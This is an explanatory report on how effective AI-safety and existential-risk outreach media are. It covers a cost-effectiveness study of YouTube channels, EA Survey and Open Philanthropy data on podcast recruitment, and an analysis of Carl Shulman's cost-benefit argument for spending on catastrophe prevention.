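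Abramovitch estimated that Miles's channel had 31.6 million minutes of viewing and cost $1 million. He gave Miles an audience weight of 12 and set the other two weights to 1, which gives about 379 million quality-adjusted minutes, or 379 per dollar. Miles replied that YouTube's own records showed 46.4 million minutes on his channel, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his videos on the channel Computerphile. He also thought he had received only about $300,000. By his calculation, the study had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, which would raise the score to between about 4,700 and 5,600 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Part of the gap is a disagreement about costs, because the $1 million was an allowance of $100,000 a year for ten years of work, whether or not anybody paid him for it.

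### How interview shows scored

Abramovitch and Chen concluded that channels that earn their own money and well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes gave the best value. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. A dollar would buy about 8 ordinary minutes through YouTube advertising, or 10 by paying people the world's average wage to watch.

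The table leaves out the judged weights. Michael Dickens, who commented on the study, calculated the views per dollar from its original data, and the last column follows from other averages he published.

| Channel | Format | Views per dollar | Minutes per dollar (average of the ten = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | Films | 36 | 2.5 |
| AI Species | Films | 35 | 2.4 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Interviews | 23 | 1.7 |
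| Future of Life Institute | Interviews and films | 35 | 1.2 |
| The AI Risk Network | Interviews | 8 | 1.0 |
| The Inside View | Mostly interviews | 7 | 0.4 |
| Robert Miles | Explainers | 7 | 0.2 |
| Rational Animations | Animated films | 5 | 0.2 |
| Trazzi's TikTok | Clips | 217 | 0.1 |
| Doom Debates | Interviews and debates | 1 | 0.1 |

Interview shows are spread over most of the table, so format isn't the only thing that matters. Cognitive Revolution, the highest of them, scores better because the study subtracts income from costs. The show cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000 from sponsors and advertising, so the study counts only about $250,000, which triples its score. This makes sense for a donor, who only has to cover the difference, but the score is a poor measure of how efficiently the show uses its time and staff.

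Some of the numbers are also wrong. The study counted 17 million views for the FLI podcast, but Trazzi pointed out that these were for the institute's whole channel, including its popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He added up the views on the podcast's own playlist and got about 1 million, which would cut its views per dollar from 35 to about 2. The study also undercounted the viewing time for his TikTok clips. The corrected figure is about 160 minutes per dollar, roughly the table's average, instead of 18.

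Where creators hadn't sent their data, the study assumed that people watched a third of each video. Viewers of Trazzi's most popular interviews watched only 12% on average, so the assumption may nearly triple the estimated minutes watched for some long podcasts. But the study covers only YouTube, and the host of Cognitive Revolution told Abramovitch that he gets more engagement from people who only listen.

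None of the four big shows is in the ranking. Chen wanted to include Patel because important people watch him, and said heads of state had publicly said they were fans. Abramovitch thought too few of Patel's videos were about AI safety. He had asked about 50 people to name YouTubers who cover the subject, and nobody mentioned Patel.

Leaving out the big shows matters because a guest doesn't pay for the production. Suppose a researcher spends $5,000 worth of time and travel on a 90-minute interview that gets a million views, and viewers watch 12% of it on average. That is 10.8 million minutes, or 2,160 minutes per dollar. Even if the three weights together cut that figure by 40%, the result is about 1,300, several times the study's figure for a good channel. A donor can't just buy more of these minutes, since the host decides whom to invite, but the low ranking of long podcasts is no reason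 for a researcher to refuse an invitation.

### The dispute over the measure

Dickens objected that counting all minutes equally favours long videos, because the hundredth minute of viewing probably matters much less than the first. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on something they watched for a minute, whereas a book that takes 1,000 minutes to read can change a career. He agreed that later minutes count for somewhat less, but said he would rather have 5 or 6 million people watch an hour (300 to 360 million minutes) than 100 million watch two minutes (200 million minutes). He therefore seems to value a minute of the long video at 55% to 65% of a minute of the short one, a much smaller discount than Dickens had in mind.

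For videos meant to get people to act, Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the proportion of viewers who do what the video asks, instead of counting minutes. His example was a video about emailing politicians over AI risk by Siliconversations, a small YouTube channel. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. A collaboration between Rational Animations and the campaign group Control AI got 1.4 million views but, as far as he could learn, led to far fewer emails.

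This works well for a video with a single request, but less well for an interview. Patel doesn't ask his viewers to email anyone, and a student who hears Christiano on his show might apply for a research job three years later. Trazzi acknowledged the problem himself and suggested comparing only channels with the same purpose, since some introduce people to the subject, some get them to act and others inform people who already work on it.

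The weights caused the sharpest disagreement. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel a combined weight of 0.2, while Trazzi, using the same definitions, arrived at 2.7. Trazzi also noted that Cognitive Revolution, whose weight was 12 times his, had republished one of his interviews, so the same conversation could count 12 times as much there as on his own channel. A better audience could justify some of this difference, but Abramovitch had also marked Trazzi down for fidelity, even though the interview was the same on both channels.

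Miles's high audience weight came from the same informal poll that left out Patel. Only about four of the 50 people polled worked in AI safety. Most of the others were at Mox, a co-working space in San Francisco, or at a local social event. Everybody named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is evidence of his influence, but it comes from a few places in one city. Trazzi thought Miles did well partly because he had started earlier than anyone else.

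Abramovitch and Chen never claimed that their weights were objective. They published the spreadsheet so that others could enter their own, and said that the study shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. But Mox, which Chen helps to run, soon used a simpler figure to promote a three-month fellowship for 20 video makers. It said that a dollar buys about 120 viewer minutes and called this "remarkable efficiency". That figure is unweighted, so every minute counts the same, regardless of who is watching or how interested they are.

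80,000 Hours has made a similar judgement about its own films, guessing that an hour of watching is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website. Its film about *AI 2027* cost about 11 cents per hour watched, so by that estimate the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between about 33 cents and $33.

### Attempts to measure changed minds

Another commenter pointed out that YouTube's figures don't show whether anyone understood a video or changed their mind. He makes interactive training films, which stop to ask viewers questions, and recommended using them. During one of his workshops, the share of participants who thought AI would matter as much as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to about 40%. The format can at least detect a change, but people who have just attended an AI workshop may say what they think the organiser wants to hear.

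The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about such risks, has used surveys to test its media work, most of it in newspapers and magazines. It found that on average 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk. Nobody seems to have surveyed the effect of an interview on a large podcast in the same way.

A student at the University of California, Berkeley, later asked for $14,800 on Manifund to improve the viewer-minute metric. The student planned to hold eight watch parties of ten people each, pay participants $40 an hour, and record what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The study could show whether viewers understand the videos that get high view counts. However, 80 people paid to watch in groups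 near a university poorly represent those who come across Yampolskiy while watching videos on their phones.

No results from the project appear to have come out. In April 2026, in a discussion called *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Chen said that Manifund had no more studies of this kind on the way, though he would love to see others do them.

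## What surveys show about the people podcasts recruited

Surveys of people who joined effective altruism (EA) can show what they credit with bringing them in. The largest is the EA Survey, which began in 2014. The research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. Open Philanthropy has also surveyed smaller groups of people who work, or might work, on existential risk.

### How the EA Survey works

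People choose whether to take the EA Survey. In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited everyone engaged with the community, "however loosely", to take the survey and included a link for sharing it. Direct emails brought in 29.4% of that year's respondents, 80,000 Hours 18.5%, and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, 14.6%. The survey had 2,078 respondents, down from more than 3,500 in 2022.

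Two survey questions are relevant to podcasts. In the first, respondents choose one of about 20 options for where they first heard of effective altruism. In the second, they choose any number of factors that were important for getting them involved, and in 2024 they chose 3.7 on average. Someone who first read about the movement in a newspaper and then spent a year listening to interviews would choose the newspaper for the first question, but could include podcasts in their answer to the second.

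The survey has listed podcasts as an answer option only since 2019. In 2018, about a fifth of the people who explained an answer of "Other" mentioned a podcast, usually Harris's or Joe Rogan's. Respondents can add which show they heard, and the survey team sorts these comments by hand.

80,000 Hours is a separate option from podcasts, and it covers the charity's website and advice as well as its own podcast. Anyone who discovered the movement through that podcast probably chose this option, so the figures for podcasts as a first-heard source are mainly about independent shows. Not many people can have discovered the movement through the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2019, because few of those who chose 80,000 Hours and explained their answer mentioned the podcast. Most had searched for something like an ethical career, followed a friend's link or found the charity in some other way.

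### How many people first heard of the movement on a podcast

In 2019, 5.6% of respondents said they had first heard of effective altruism through a podcast, and in 2020 about 7% did. Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein, in *EA Survey 2020*, found that the share was much higher among people who got involved that year, at 15.2%, nearly as high as for 80,000 Hours (16.5%) or personal contacts (17.1%). Of the comments about podcasts, 59% named Harris. If the same proportion held among the newcomers, about one in eleven of them first heard of effective altruism from him.

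Open Philanthropy also attributed the surge mostly to Harris, who interviewed MacAskill again and announced his own pledge in 2020. Respondents who remember the podcast may not know who else was involved. Luke, from Giving What We Can, later commented that his organisation had done a lot of work behind the scenes on Harris's announcement, but that the resulting recruits would appear in the survey as coming from the podcast.

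The 15.2% may be too high as a measure of lasting recruitment, because it includes newcomers who would soon lose interest. In a comment under *EA Survey 2020*, a member of the survey team compared the 2020 answers with those from 2019. Among people who had joined between about 2014 and 2017, the share who came through podcasts had shrunk, while the share who came through personal contacts was steadier. This suggests that people who came through podcasts left sooner, or at least stopped answering the survey sooner.

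Harris remained far ahead of other hosts, accounting for 62.6% of the podcasts named in *EA Survey 2022*. Sleegers and Moss calculated the figure from the comments after a reader, Rockwell, asked which podcasts people had meant. Rockwell said that the New York effective altruism group had seen an influx of Harris's listeners over the previous several months.

In 2024, 136 people named a podcast as the source they heard from first, again about 7% of those who answered. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

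| Podcast | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Making Sense (Sam Harris) | 50.7% | 69 |
| Not named | 13.2% | 18 |
| The Tim Ferriss Show | 8.8% | 12 |
| Rationally Speaking | 7.4% | 10 |
| The Ezra Klein Show | 5.1% | 7 |
| All others | 14.7% | 20 |

Harris's share seems to have fallen since 2022, but the 2024 percentages include people who didn't name a show. Among those who did, 58% named Harris. A change of four percentage points means little with 118 people. The numbers for the other hosts are so small that four more responses from Klein's listeners would have put him ahead of Rationally Speaking, Julia Galef's show about reasoning.

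About six times as many people mentioned Harris as Ferriss in the 2024 survey, up from about four times as many in 2019, when roughly 17 people mentioned Ferriss. The gap is much wider in Giving What We Can's records, which include hundreds of Harris's listeners and eight of Ferriss's. Some of Ferriss's listeners probably joined the movement without pledging, or pledged too early for those records to count them.

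Audience size is a poor guide to these results. MacAskill had also been on Rogan's show to promote *Doing Good Better*, but only three or four people mentioned Rogan in 2019. Rogan's listeners may have been less interested in ethics or charity, and may also have been less likely to see the survey.

Podcasts have introduced fewer people to effective altruism recently. They were most important for people who joined between 2015 and 2022, and their share then fell. By contrast, 24.6% of the newest group in the 2024 survey first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours, its highest share in any group. The collapse of FTX in late 2022 may have made hosts less keen to promote effective altruism, or listeners less keen to join. Harris also hadn't released another free introduction like his 2020 episode. The survey can't show how much either mattered.

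### Which interviews people remembered

The 2019 comments also show which guests people had heard. Of the 115 people who gave details about a podcast, 63% mentioned MacAskill, 9% mentioned the philosopher Peter Singer, and only about one person mentioned Nick Bostrom. In the previous year's comments, the survey team found at least one about Harris's interview with Singer and none about his interview with Yudkowsky, though the Yudkowsky interview had been out for only a few months.

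The podcasts that brought people into effective altruism were mostly conversations about giving and doing good, with existential risk as one subject among several. The interviews with Bostrom and Yudkowsky may still have recruited people, because the survey question is about effective altruism, a term that a listener might never hear in two hours on AI. An engineer who heard Yudkowsky, became worried and took a job in AI safety might not think of the interview when answering. If the engineer had no other connection with the movement, they probably wouldn't see the survey at all.

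### Who the podcasts recruited

Men and white people were more likely than others to have come through podcasts. The table shows the 2024 results for both questions.

| Respondents | Podcast was first-heard source | Podcasts were important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.3% | 22.4% |
| Women | 4.4% | 18.3% |
| White | 8.6% | 22.1% |
| Other ethnicities | 2.9% | 14.3% |

Men were nearly twice as likely as women to have first heard of the movement on a podcast. Because most respondents were also men, men outnumbered women about five to one among podcast recruits, compared with 2.6 to one in the whole survey. White respondents were three times as likely as others to say they first heard of the movement on a podcast.

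The gaps are much narrower in the last column. Women were only slightly less likely than men to say podcasts had been important for getting them involved. One explanation is that people choose an unfamiliar show for its host and usual subjects, but listen to shows about effective altruism because they already know the movement. The first group would then resemble the host's audience, and the second would be more like the movement's existing members.

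The details about Harris's recruits support this. Sleegers and Moss reported that 125 men and 19 women named him in 2022, with an average age of 31. Men made up 87% of this group, compared with 66% of all respondents, and 86% of the group was white, compared with 78%. Harris said that only 16% of his Twitter followers were women. Twitter followers aren't the same as listeners, but the similarity suggests that the gender imbalance came mainly from who listens to Harris and not from anything MacAskill said.

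Podcast recruits were at first less involved in the movement than others. The survey measures engagement on a five-point scale. Someone at the fourth point has, for example, been to an effective altruism conference or applied for career coaching, and someone at the fifth helps lead a group or works at an effective altruist organisation. In 2020 people with lower scores were significantly more likely to have come through podcasts, and in 2022 they were still slightly more likely. Most of this difference was probably because podcast recruits were new. By 2022 they had been in the movement for 2.6 years on average, compared with 4.8 years for people who had come through TED talks.

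Of the people who named Harris in 2022, 79 were highly engaged and 66 were less engaged. By 2024, the difference in engagement between podcast recruits and others was no longer clear. The remaining recruits may have become more involved, or the least interested may have left.

### Open Philanthropy's survey of longtermists

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people about what had helped them into work on the long-term future. Many of them worked on existential risk, and most were known to Open Philanthropy's staff or advisers, who expected them to do especially valuable work. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, says it was invitation-only and went into more depth than the EA Survey, which had about ten times as many respondents.

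Respondents described in their own words how they had come across effective altruism or related ideas, and Rose sorted the answers. About 2%, or only about four people, had first come across them through a podcast, compared with about 7% in that year's EA Survey.

Open Philanthropy attributes the gap mainly to when people joined. Half of its respondents had come across the ideas by about 2015, before Harris's first interview with MacAskill and the start of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Among EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017, only 3% had first heard of the movement on a podcast. With just 217 people, the difference between 2% and 3% could easily be chance.

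Open Philanthropy's selection method also excluded recent recruits. It asked its advisers to name people who had come to their attention since 2017, which happened on average two to four years after those people first encountered the ideas. To be included, a student who heard Harris in 2020 would have needed to become known to an adviser within months. The survey therefore can't show whether the 2020 surge produced researchers. It also took place before most of the interviews about AI on large video podcasts.

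The two surveys also defined first contact differently. Open Philanthropy included contact with related ideas, such as Bostrom's work on existential risk and the writing about reasoning on LessWrong, an online forum Yudkowsky founded. Someone who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 and heard about effective altruism from Harris in 2016 would count as a reader of Bostrom in Open Philanthropy's survey and as a podcast recruit in the EA Survey.

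Rose argues that each respondent might do a great deal of good, so even something that only five of them found useful is worth knowing about. By that standard, a podcast that recruits only four people could still matter if they go on to do important research. But the survey doesn't show whether these four would have found the field anyway.

### What podcasts do after first contact

In the 2024 EA Survey, roughly one in five respondents said that podcasts had been important for getting them involved, about three times the proportion who had first heard of effective altruism on one. Highly engaged people were more likely to say so (22.8%) than less engaged people (16.5%). This may be partly because highly engaged people have had more time to try everything, since they also gave more credit to books, groups and conferences.

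Few people seem to have discovered effective altruism through the 80,000 Hours podcast, but 20.6% of respondents to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* chose it when asked to pick up to three things that had most increased their ability to do good. Slightly more chose books about effective altruism (21.5%), and many more chose the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%) and personal contacts (38.7%). Women and non-binary people chose the podcast less often than men did, but they chose the website at least as often.

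Respondents also reported what had made them more or less likely to stay in the movement over the previous year. Most had listened to the 80,000 Hours podcast or had other significant contact with it. They rated it and the other influences on the list overwhelmingly positively or neutrally, and fewer than 15% of those who had encountered any given influence said it had made them less likely to stay. However, people whom a podcast had put off completely would rarely have taken the survey. Rethink Priorities adds that respondents may avoid things they expect to dislike, so persuading more people to listen might not bring the same benefits.

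By the 2024 survey, the question covered only the previous 12 months and people could choose any number of influences. About 14% chose the 80,000 Hours podcast. Because the wording changed, it is impossible to tell whether the show had become less influential since 2020. 80,000 Hours points out that the podcast did about as well in 2024 as EA Global, the movement's main conference series.

Hutchinson's other figure comes from Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, in which 45% of the respondents whom 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced named the podcast as an important influence. If 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced half of the people surveyed, the podcast would have been important to about 22% of all respondents. If it had influenced a quarter, the podcast would have been important to about 11%.

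The 45% is compatible with the 2% from Open Philanthropy's earlier survey, because a podcast can influence people who were already interested. Suppose a biology student hears about pandemic risks from a friend, then listens to ten interviews with people who work on them and decides to apply for a job. The student would name only the friend in a survey about first contact, but might rate the podcast as equally or more important in a survey about influences.

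*Lateral workshop applications*, advice from a workshop's organisers to future applicants, recommends the 80,000 Hours podcast as a good place to start learning about AI risks, along with LessWrong and the AI Futures Project's scenarios. The recommendation gives people who have already found the workshop a reason to listen, but it doesn't show how many accepted applicants did.

### How far the answers can be trusted

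The EA Survey probably exaggerates the influence of organisations that promote the survey. Rethink Priorities tested this by excluding everyone who had come to the 2024 survey through 80,000 Hours. The share of respondents who first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours fell from 15.8% to 11.5%, and the share who called it important for getting involved fell from 59.2% to 53.2%. Excluding Astral Codex Ten's readers reduced the share who first heard of effective altruism through that blog from 8.4% to 4.6%.

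These checks correct too much. People whom 80,000 Hours recruited are more likely to read its emails, so removing everyone who reached the survey through them also removes many people it did recruit. Its true share among people like the respondents is probably between the two figures. In the 2020 survey, the same check reduced its share from 12.8% to about 8%, but it was still one of the most common sources.

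The survey may undercount the people Harris recruited. A listener who set up a monthly donation after hearing him, but never joined a group or read the Effective Altruism Forum, had little chance of seeing it. Giving What We Can's records contain about 600 people who mentioned Harris, roughly four times as many as the 2022 survey. The survey is therefore more useful for learning what kind of people stayed in touch with the movement than for estimating how many people Harris persuaded.

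Sleegers and Moss recruit many more highly engaged people than casual readers, and this is hard to correct by giving some answers more weight than others. A pollster who interviews too many graduates can adjust the results because a census shows how many graduates there are. No census of effective altruists exists, so Sleegers and Moss don't know how many casual readers they miss.

Only about a quarter of the 2022 respondents could be matched to a 2024 response. The others may have left the movement, ignored the survey or used a different email address. About 145 people mentioned Harris in 2022 and 69 did in 2024. The total number of respondents also fell, but not by enough to explain this drop. Part of the drop may be because 18 people in 2024 didn't say which podcast they had heard.

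Even people who stay may misremember how they first heard of effective altruism. In the 2018 survey, six respondents said they first heard of it from 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before the charity existed. They may have confused it with Giving What We Can, which had many of the same founders and staff. A similar mistake about a podcast would be much harder to notice, because nobody can check which of several interviews a person heard first.

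The single-answer question also misses cases where more than one source played a part. Some people who chose a personal contact in 2024 explained that the contact had sent them to 80,000 Hours or GiveWell. If a friend recommends an interview, the listener can reasonably choose either the friend or the podcast. Rose had to make a similar choice when sorting the life stories in Open Philanthropy's survey, and counted a friend as the source only if the friend had played a central part.

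Rose calls that survey's answers "primarily data about success stories", because Open Philanthropy invited people who were already doing well or looked promising. It heard very little from people who had started towards the field and turned back. A podcast might encourage some listeners and put off others, and only the first group would appear in the results.

Neither organisation publishes individual answers that would let an outsider trace a named researcher's or official's path from a podcast episode to a job. The EA Survey's respondents haven't consented to their data being made public, and Open Philanthropy withheld some results to protect privacy. Open Philanthropy also chose not to publish a full ranking of the organisations, books and other influences it asked about. Readers have to rely on the totals and on the judgement of the people who sorted the answers.

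### From effective altruism to existential risk

People can join effective altruism without working on existential risk. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan summarises the 2024 answers of roughly 1,850 people. Around 70% rated the risks from AI as a top or near-top priority, but about as many said the same of global health, and a person who rates both highly can still give only to malaria charities.

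Only 28.7% of respondents that year said their main way of doing good was working full time on an important problem of any kind. Another 26.5% mainly gave money, and 26% were building skills for later. If Harris's 69 recruits were typical, about 20 of them worked full time on such a problem, and if half of those chose existential risk, about ten worked on it. This rough estimate covers only people who answered the survey, and the real number could be several times higher because many others never saw it.

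Recruits may also change their minds about what matters most. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* reports that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk (about 23% of all respondents). A listener who joined because of Harris's enthusiasm for cheap bednets could be working on pandemics five years later. In that case the podcast brought the person into the movement, but friends, books or other interviews they encountered afterwards may have influenced their career more.

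Counting people who work on AI safety but don't identify with effective altruism would require a different survey. Training programmes could ask their applicants about podcasts, but the evidence they publish about their own results is mostly weak. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* examines 17 programmes, only two of which publish the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programmes that estimate what participants would have done without the programme base the estimate on participants' own answers.

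The same review suggests a better method, which is to compare applicants who just got into a programme with those who just missed. Most programmes could do this because they score their applicants and reject a large majority. If the two groups were similar beforehand, a later difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. Podcasts can't be studied this way because anyone can listen, but programmes could ask every applicant which interviews they had heard and whether they heard them before or after becoming interested in the field. The answers would include people who later took other jobs, whom surveys of existing staff and members usually miss.

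## What a long interview can and cannot do for an argument

Surveys can show that a podcast mattered to someone, but not how a guest made the case for an idea. Carl Shulman's conversation with Rob Wiblin on The 80,000 Hours Podcast, released on October 5, 2021, is a good interview to examine because anyone with a calculator can check its central argument. Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that governments should spend much more on preventing existential catastrophes even if they care only about people alive today.

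### Shulman's sum

When a US agency considers a safety rule, it already compares the rule's cost with the value of the lives it would save, using a fixed dollar value per life. Economists usually work out that value from what people accept or pay for small changes in risk. If workers want an extra $400 a year to take on a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them receive $4 million for one expected death.

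80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021) gives $4 million as the most that agencies would pay, depending on the agency. The rest of the sum has three steps:

1. About 325 million Americans at $4 million each come to $1,300 trillion.
2. If the chance of extinction over the next century is one in six, the expected loss is about $217 trillion.
3. Cutting that risk by 1% is therefore worth about $2.2 trillion.

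The 1% reduction is relative, lowering the risk from 16.67% to 16.5%. A reduction of a full percentage point would be worth $13 trillion rather than $2.2 trillion. Shulman thought a well-run programme could achieve the 1% reduction for much less than $2.2 trillion, with benefits probably more than 1,000 times the cost, which implies a cost below about $2.2 billion.

The one in six is Toby Ord's figure for all existential catastrophes, though the episode notes and the introduction to Ord's interview with Klein treat it as the chance of extinction. Existential catastrophes also include permanent tyranny, which a sum based on deaths can't count in the same way. The sum also applies a century of risk to people alive today, many of whom will die of other causes before the century ends. The table shows how much such assumptions affect the result.

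| Assumptions | Value of cutting the risk by 1% |
|---|---|
| As in the interview | $2.2 trillion |
| $10 million per life, nearer to what agencies now use | $5.4 trillion |
| Only the next ten years of the risk, spread evenly over the century | about $235 billion |
| A risk of 1 in 100 over the century | $130 billion |
| A risk of 1 in 100, and only the next ten years of it | about $13 billion |

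Even the lowest value is six times $2.2 billion. Someone who rejects longtermism and thinks Ord's estimate is far too pessimistic could still accept Shulman's conclusion if he is right about the price. If the reduction cost $50 billion, that person should refuse to pay, but someone who shares Ord's estimate should still agree to pay. The remaining disagreement is about probabilities and costs, which is what Shulman wanted to show.

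It is also awkward to multiply the value of a life by a whole population, because the result, $1,300 trillion, is more than 50 years of American economic output, and nobody could pay it. The final step is easier to defend, because it depends on whether each American would pay about $6,700, or $67 a year for a century, to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 600. But governments don't apply the value consistently. They spend far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease, and a transport department that uses the figure to assess a safety rule may spend most of its budget on roads that let people drive further and faster.

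Shulman later developed the argument with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which argues that a democratic government can't base its policy on longtermism, because the usual longtermist argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. The paper's figures are more cautious than the podcast's. Shulman and Thornley value a 0.1-percentage-point cut in this decade's risk of global catastrophe at $1.27 trillion or more, which falls to $646 billion after a steep discount for delay. The measures they propose would cost $400 billion.

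In the paper, the benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, compared with more than 1,000 times in the interview. The two ratios aren't directly comparable, since the first projects anybody funds should be the cheapest and the discount is deliberately harsh. But a listener who remembered only the interview's ratio would probably think the case is much more one-sided than it is in the paper.

In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden dispute whether extinction deserves special priority over other catastrophes, but they agree that many measures against these risks are likely to pass a standard cost-benefit test.

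### What the rest of the interview added

The sum takes about a minute to explain in an episode that lasts three hours and 49 minutes. Much of the rest of the episode covers questions a doubtful listener might ask. The times below come from the episode's chapter list.

| Question | Minutes |
|---|---|
| What is strong longtermism, and does the case need it? | 7 |
| Why do governments prepare so badly for disasters? | 8 |
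| How does this compare with GiveWell's charities? | 16 |
| What could anyone do about asteroids, volcanoes, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics? | 45 |
| Haven't people raised false alarms before? | 15 |
| Isn't it suspicious that the argument supports what its author already believed? | 8 |
| How hard would it be to convince governments? | 7 |
| Should people act on an argument just because they can't refute it? | 11 |

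The interview first defined strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most when people choose what to do. Shulman spent four and a half minutes explaining why he wasn't excited by this view, and another three explaining why people don't need to accept it to want less existential risk. Listeners who had expected to hear about trillions of unborn people could then judge his calculation without arguing about those people.

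The comparison with GiveWell matters because a government's test is much easier to pass than a donor's. An agency may approve a rule that saves one life for $3 million, but Harris had told his listeners that about $3,500 spent on bednets would save a life. If the ratio of benefits to costs were 1,000 to 1, Shulman's programme would save an American life for about $4,000, nearly as little as bednets. If it protected everyone in the world equally, it would cost about $160 per life saved. If the ratio were 1.6 to 1, as in the later paper, a government should still fund the programme, but a donor who counted only American lives should buy bednets instead.

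The 15 minutes on false alarms supported a different premise. If experts in earlier decades had repeatedly predicted disasters that never came, listeners would have a reason to discount Ord's one-in-six estimate. "Suspicious convergence" is a related worry. Someone who cares about existential risk because of future generations, and then concludes that reducing it is also the most cost-effective way to help people alive today, may have checked the second argument less carefully.

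Shulman also had to explain why governments hadn't already acted if the case was so clear. He answered that voters forget rare disasters. Spending on flood defences rises for a few years after a bad flood and then falls, although the yearly chance of another flood hasn't changed. He expected the problem to be worse for threats nobody has experienced. By then Covid-19 had cost more than $10 trillion, and governments were still slow to pay for protection against the next pandemic.

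### What a short version loses

News stories about asteroids make nearly the same argument in a few hundred words. Axios' *Who's really spending longtermist billions* (2022) described a $142.7 million budget to speed up NASA's search for dangerous asteroids, $55 million more than the agency had requested. It cited a National Research Council estimate that asteroids kill roughly 100 people a year on average, and explained that this average reflects a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. At $4 million a life, those deaths cost $400 million a year, so the story contained nearly everything a reader needed to see why the search might be worth its budget.

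A short article can even explain the dollar value assigned to a life. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the judge and economist Richard Posner had used $2 million, while the US government had used up to $9.1 million per American life. An asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people would therefore cause $3,000 trillion of damage at Posner's figure and more than four times as much at the government's.

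Asteroids suit this treatment because astronomers can estimate how often they hit. Few readers will dispute the rate, though they may dispute whose lives to count. In the interview, Shulman put the rate for asteroids as big as the one that killed the dinosaurs at about "one in a million centuries". At his value per life, preventing such an impact would be worth only about $13 million a year counting American lives alone, and about $320 million counting everyone on Earth. Smaller asteroids, which hit more often, add to the case for searching.

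AI and engineered pandemics have no comparable record. A news item could print "one in six" and the $2.2 trillion, but it would have little room to explain where the one in six came from, what the money would buy, how the price compares with that of bednets, or why earlier warnings had failed. It would still be easy to understand, but a sceptical reader could not tell whether Shulman had considered the obvious objections.

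Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same idea. Nanda argued that people need to accept only one of two claims: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction in their lifetime, or that biology has at least a 0.1% chance. Every further claim, particularly one about moral philosophy, gives the listener another chance to reject the argument. If people have an independent 80% chance of accepting each step, 64% will accept a two-step argument and only 26% a six-step one.

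A long interview makes sense if the extra time makes listeners more likely to accept each step of the argument. If a good explanation persuades 95% of listeners of each of the six steps, 74% will accept them all. Nanda thought it unreasonable to dismiss such important claims without a few hours of careful reading, so he meant his short pitch only to start a discussion. Ideally, he would then talk with the other person for at least ten minutes about whatever they doubted. Wiblin could only guess what his listeners doubted, so he had to cover many objections in the hope of addressing the right one.

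One person who replied to Nanda thought his version was too short even as an introduction. Someone already working on factory farming will agree that extinction is important and neglected, then say the same about their own cause. They also need reasons to believe that a particular plan would reduce the risk, since careless work on AI or biology could increase it. The commenter thought such a case was "necessarily detailed and in-depth". The 45 minutes Shulman spent on possible solutions are much closer to what the commenter wanted.

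Interviews of this length began as a way to save work rather than as a strategy for persuasion. Wiblin was interviewing experts for 80,000 Hours' written career guides and found it laborious to condense what they said. He put the recordings online instead, partly because he was procrastinating over the articles. That left listeners to pick out the main argument themselves.

Some of them later used the Shulman interview as a reference. Rationally Speaking's *Humanity on the precipice* (2021) linked to it two months later, after Ord and Julia Galef mentioned it on her show. Lizka's *Intro to existential risk* (2022) included the transcript in a reading list for newcomers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where its estimated reading time was 178 minutes. The other texts shown on the list were far shorter.

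### Research on listening and trust

Most research on whether people learn as much from listening as from reading uses recordings far shorter than Shulman's interview. *Listening Ears or Reading Eyes* (Clinton-Lisell, 2022) combined 46 studies with 4,687 participants and found no clear overall difference in comprehension. Readers did slightly better than listeners when they could read at their own pace, and about a third of a standard deviation better on questions that required inference. This puts podcasts about existential risk at a disadvantage, because listeners have to work out how each step of the argument supports the next.

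A smaller experiment found a much bigger gap. Daniel and Woody (2010), in *They Hear, But Do Not Listen*, gave 48 psychology students the same material either as an article or as a podcast of about 20 minutes. The students used it in their own time and took a quiz in class two days later. Readers scored 81% on average and listeners 59%. A fan of Wiblin's show may concentrate harder than students who hadn't chosen the subject. But they may also be driving, and usually won't rewind to check whether the 1% was a share of the risk or a percentage point.

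A parasocial relationship is a listener's one-sided sense of knowing and trusting a host. Horton and Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, when they described how television presenters talk to viewers as if to friends. Podcast hosts have more time to create this feeling, often through headphones and over several years. In a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey of US adults, 87% of those who heard news on podcasts expected it to be mostly accurate. Thirty-one per cent trusted it more than news from other sources, and 15% trusted it less. Surveys like this can't separate the effect of listening from people choosing hosts they already trust.

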